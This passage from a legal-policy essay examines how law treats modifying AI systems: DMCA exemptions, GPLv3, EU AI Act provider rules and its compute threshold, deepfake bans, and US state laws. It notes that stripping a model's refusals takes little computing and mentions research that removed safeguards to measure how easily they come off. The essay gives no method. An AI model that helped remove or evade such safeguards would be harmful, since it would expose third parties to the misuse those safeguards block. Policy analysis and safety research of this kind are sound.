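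Exemptions from section 1201 can permit a farmer to break a digital lock, but they don't lift the ban on selling a tool for breaking it. They also expire after three years unless the Librarian of Congress renews them.

Locks can also hide misconduct by the manufacturer. In July 2015 the EPA urged the Copyright Office not to let car owners circumvent the locks on vehicle software, because some would tamper with emission controls. Two months later the agency accused Volkswagen of programming its diesel cars to recognise official tests and run their emission controls fully only during those tests. University researchers had noticed the difference by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine. It had done far more damage than most mechanics could, and the locks made its software harder for outsiders to examine. In October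 2015 the Copyright Office supported exemptions for vehicle repair and security research.

AI researchers also have an interest in exceptions for research. Hossain and colleagues had to remove safeguards to measure how easily they come off, so a ban on removal without such an exception would have made their experiments illegal.

Some programmers have used copyright to protect users' ability to modify software. Version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), published in 2007, was a response to the TiVo video recorder. TiVo had released the source code of the recorder's GPL programs, as version 2 required, but the recorder would not run modified copies. Under version 3, a company that sells a consumer device containing software under that license must also supply whatever buyers need to install and run their own versions, including any secret keys. The device may not stop a program from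 working just because someone modified it.

The clause allows the company to store the program in memory that nobody, including the company, can change. The company can also withdraw its warranty for modified software and refuse network access to a device whose changes harm the network. The clause doesn't cover equipment made for hospitals or factories. But a consumer version of the hospital's locked AI machine would probably break the licence if its approved program contained version 3 code, because the machine would block any altered program from using the model. The vendor would have to hand over the keys or write the program without such code.

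Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, kept it under version 2 of the GNU General Public License, partly because he thought hardware makers should be free to decide what their machines run. Supporters of version 3 replied that the freedom to change a program is worth little if the changed program won't run. Their argument is convincing for a video recorder, where the owner bears most of the consequences, but weaker for a safeguard that protects other people.

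### EU rules on high-risk systems

European law mostly leaves people free to modify AI systems but can make them responsible for the result. The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the provider, the person or company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Under Article 25, someone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system by doing any of the following:

- putting their own name or trademark on it;
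- making a substantial modification to it, if it remains high-risk;
- changing the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the original provider did not foresee it in its assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its intended purpose. For example, the Act treats software for ranking job applicants as high-risk and requires that people be able to oversee it. If a recruitment agency buys such software and rewrites it so that no recruiter can overrule a rejection, the agency would probably become the provider. It would then have to repeat the assessment, and the altered system would fail.

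This closely resembles the Clean Air Act, because both specify the safeguard and hold the person who removes it responsible. The amount of work it takes to modify the system doesn't matter. An employer who gives a general chatbot a page of instructions for ranking applicants could become a provider without training the model.

The original provider is no longer responsible for that particular system but normally has to give the new provider information and technical help. It can avoid this duty to help with a licence term that clearly forbids anyone to turn its system into a high-risk one.

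None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on who counts as the provider of such a model. According to the law firm Freshfields, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the change makes a significant difference to its generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm). The Commission assumes the difference is significant if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms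 this threshold and says that people who fine-tune a model will cross it only in exceptional circumstances.

For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the line is

10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A fine-tuning run of 10²¹ operations is large for a hobbyist. At the speed and price assumed earlier for a data-centre chip, it would take one chip about a month and cost roughly $2,100. Reaching the threshold would take about 3,300 times as much computing and cost nearly $7 million. Removing a model's refusals can take much less computing than the hobbyist's run.

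Freshfields explains that if the developer doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing the original model took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models. The lower threshold, about 3.3 × 10²² operations, is still 33 times the size of the example run.

Large gains in ability have usually taken a lot of computing, so computing is a reasonable measure of whether someone has made a model more capable, but it is a poor measure of whether they have made it less safe. The threshold spares thousands of small businesses from paperwork when they adapt a model to their own documents, but it also exempts everyone who strips out refusals. The guidelines are not binding law, so the EU's Court of Justice could decide that a change that takes little computing but has a large effect on systemic risk also makes someone a provider.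 The FAQ's wording suggests that the Commission won't argue for this.

A developer whose modifications cross the threshold takes on duties that depend on the original model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the developer normally has to document only the changes and the data used for them. If the original model carries systemic risk, the developer must meet every duty for such models and notify the Commission.

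Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the threshold applies only to changes made by others, and that anything the original provider does to its model is part of the same model's life cycle. A company that removed the refusals from its own model would therefore still have a provider's duties, while someone else who did the same to a downloaded copy would normally have none. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, so there has been little time for an enforcement record to develop.

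### Laws aimed at the harm

A ban on a harmful result doesn't need a compute threshold. The changes to the AI Act that postponed the high-risk rules also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026. The bans should cover a system for undressing people in photographs whether a company used 10²⁵ operations or 10¹⁹ to build it.

The Act mainly regulates products and professional users, and it exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of users. Criminal law may therefore have to deal with C, who used AI at home to make fake nude pictures of a colleague. A separate 2024 EU directive requires member states, by June 2027, to make it a crime to share such fakes publicly when this is likely to cause serious harm.

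American federal law is similar in this respect. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures of people without their consent, including realistic fakes. Since May 2026, online platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. C can go to prison for posting such pictures, but the Act doesn't make it a crime for B to publish the stripped model that C used, or for C to make the pictures and keep them private.

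### State laws and fine-tuning

California and New York have passed laws on the most powerful models, but they seem to cover almost no one who fine-tunes one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning counts towards the total, but a person appears to count as a developer only if they used that much computing themselves. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, since amendments in 2026, has closely followed California's definitions.

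An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have dealt with modified copies more directly. Someone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, would have become responsible for the new version. Otherwise, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that modified copies did not cause catastrophic harm. Opponents argued that no publisher of open weights could promise this, and the governor vetoed the bill in 2024. The present law does not place that burden on the original developer, but it leaves modified copies largely uncovered.

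Another Californian statute does protect one safeguard against modification. The AI Transparency Act, due to apply from August 2026, requires large providers of image, video and audio generators to put a hidden mark in their output. A provider that licenses its system to another company must require that company to keep the marking. If the provider learns that the company has disabled it, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the company must then stop using the system. From 2027, websites that offer models for download may not knowingly offer generators that don't add such marks.

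Stable Diffusion's watermark had no legal protection of this kind. The Californian scheme requires the original developer to enforce its licence, which most developers have shown little interest in doing. The scheme also depends on the developer finding out that the marking has been removed, and a person who removes it at home is unlikely to report it.

A state law doesn't have to mention modification to bind developers who modify a system. In August 2025, Illinois banned anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. A start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model to act as a therapist and offers it to people in Illinois breaks this law, however little training it did, but the company that published the original model probably does not.

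Public authorities have also used older laws against such businesses. In the San Francisco City Attorney's case over "undressing" websites, one operator, Briver, agreed in 2025 to pay $100,000 and to stop. The city could find Briver because the company ran a public website, much as the EPA could find companies that sold delete tunes. Someone who runs the same kind of model at home is harder to find, as is the owner of a single deleted truck.
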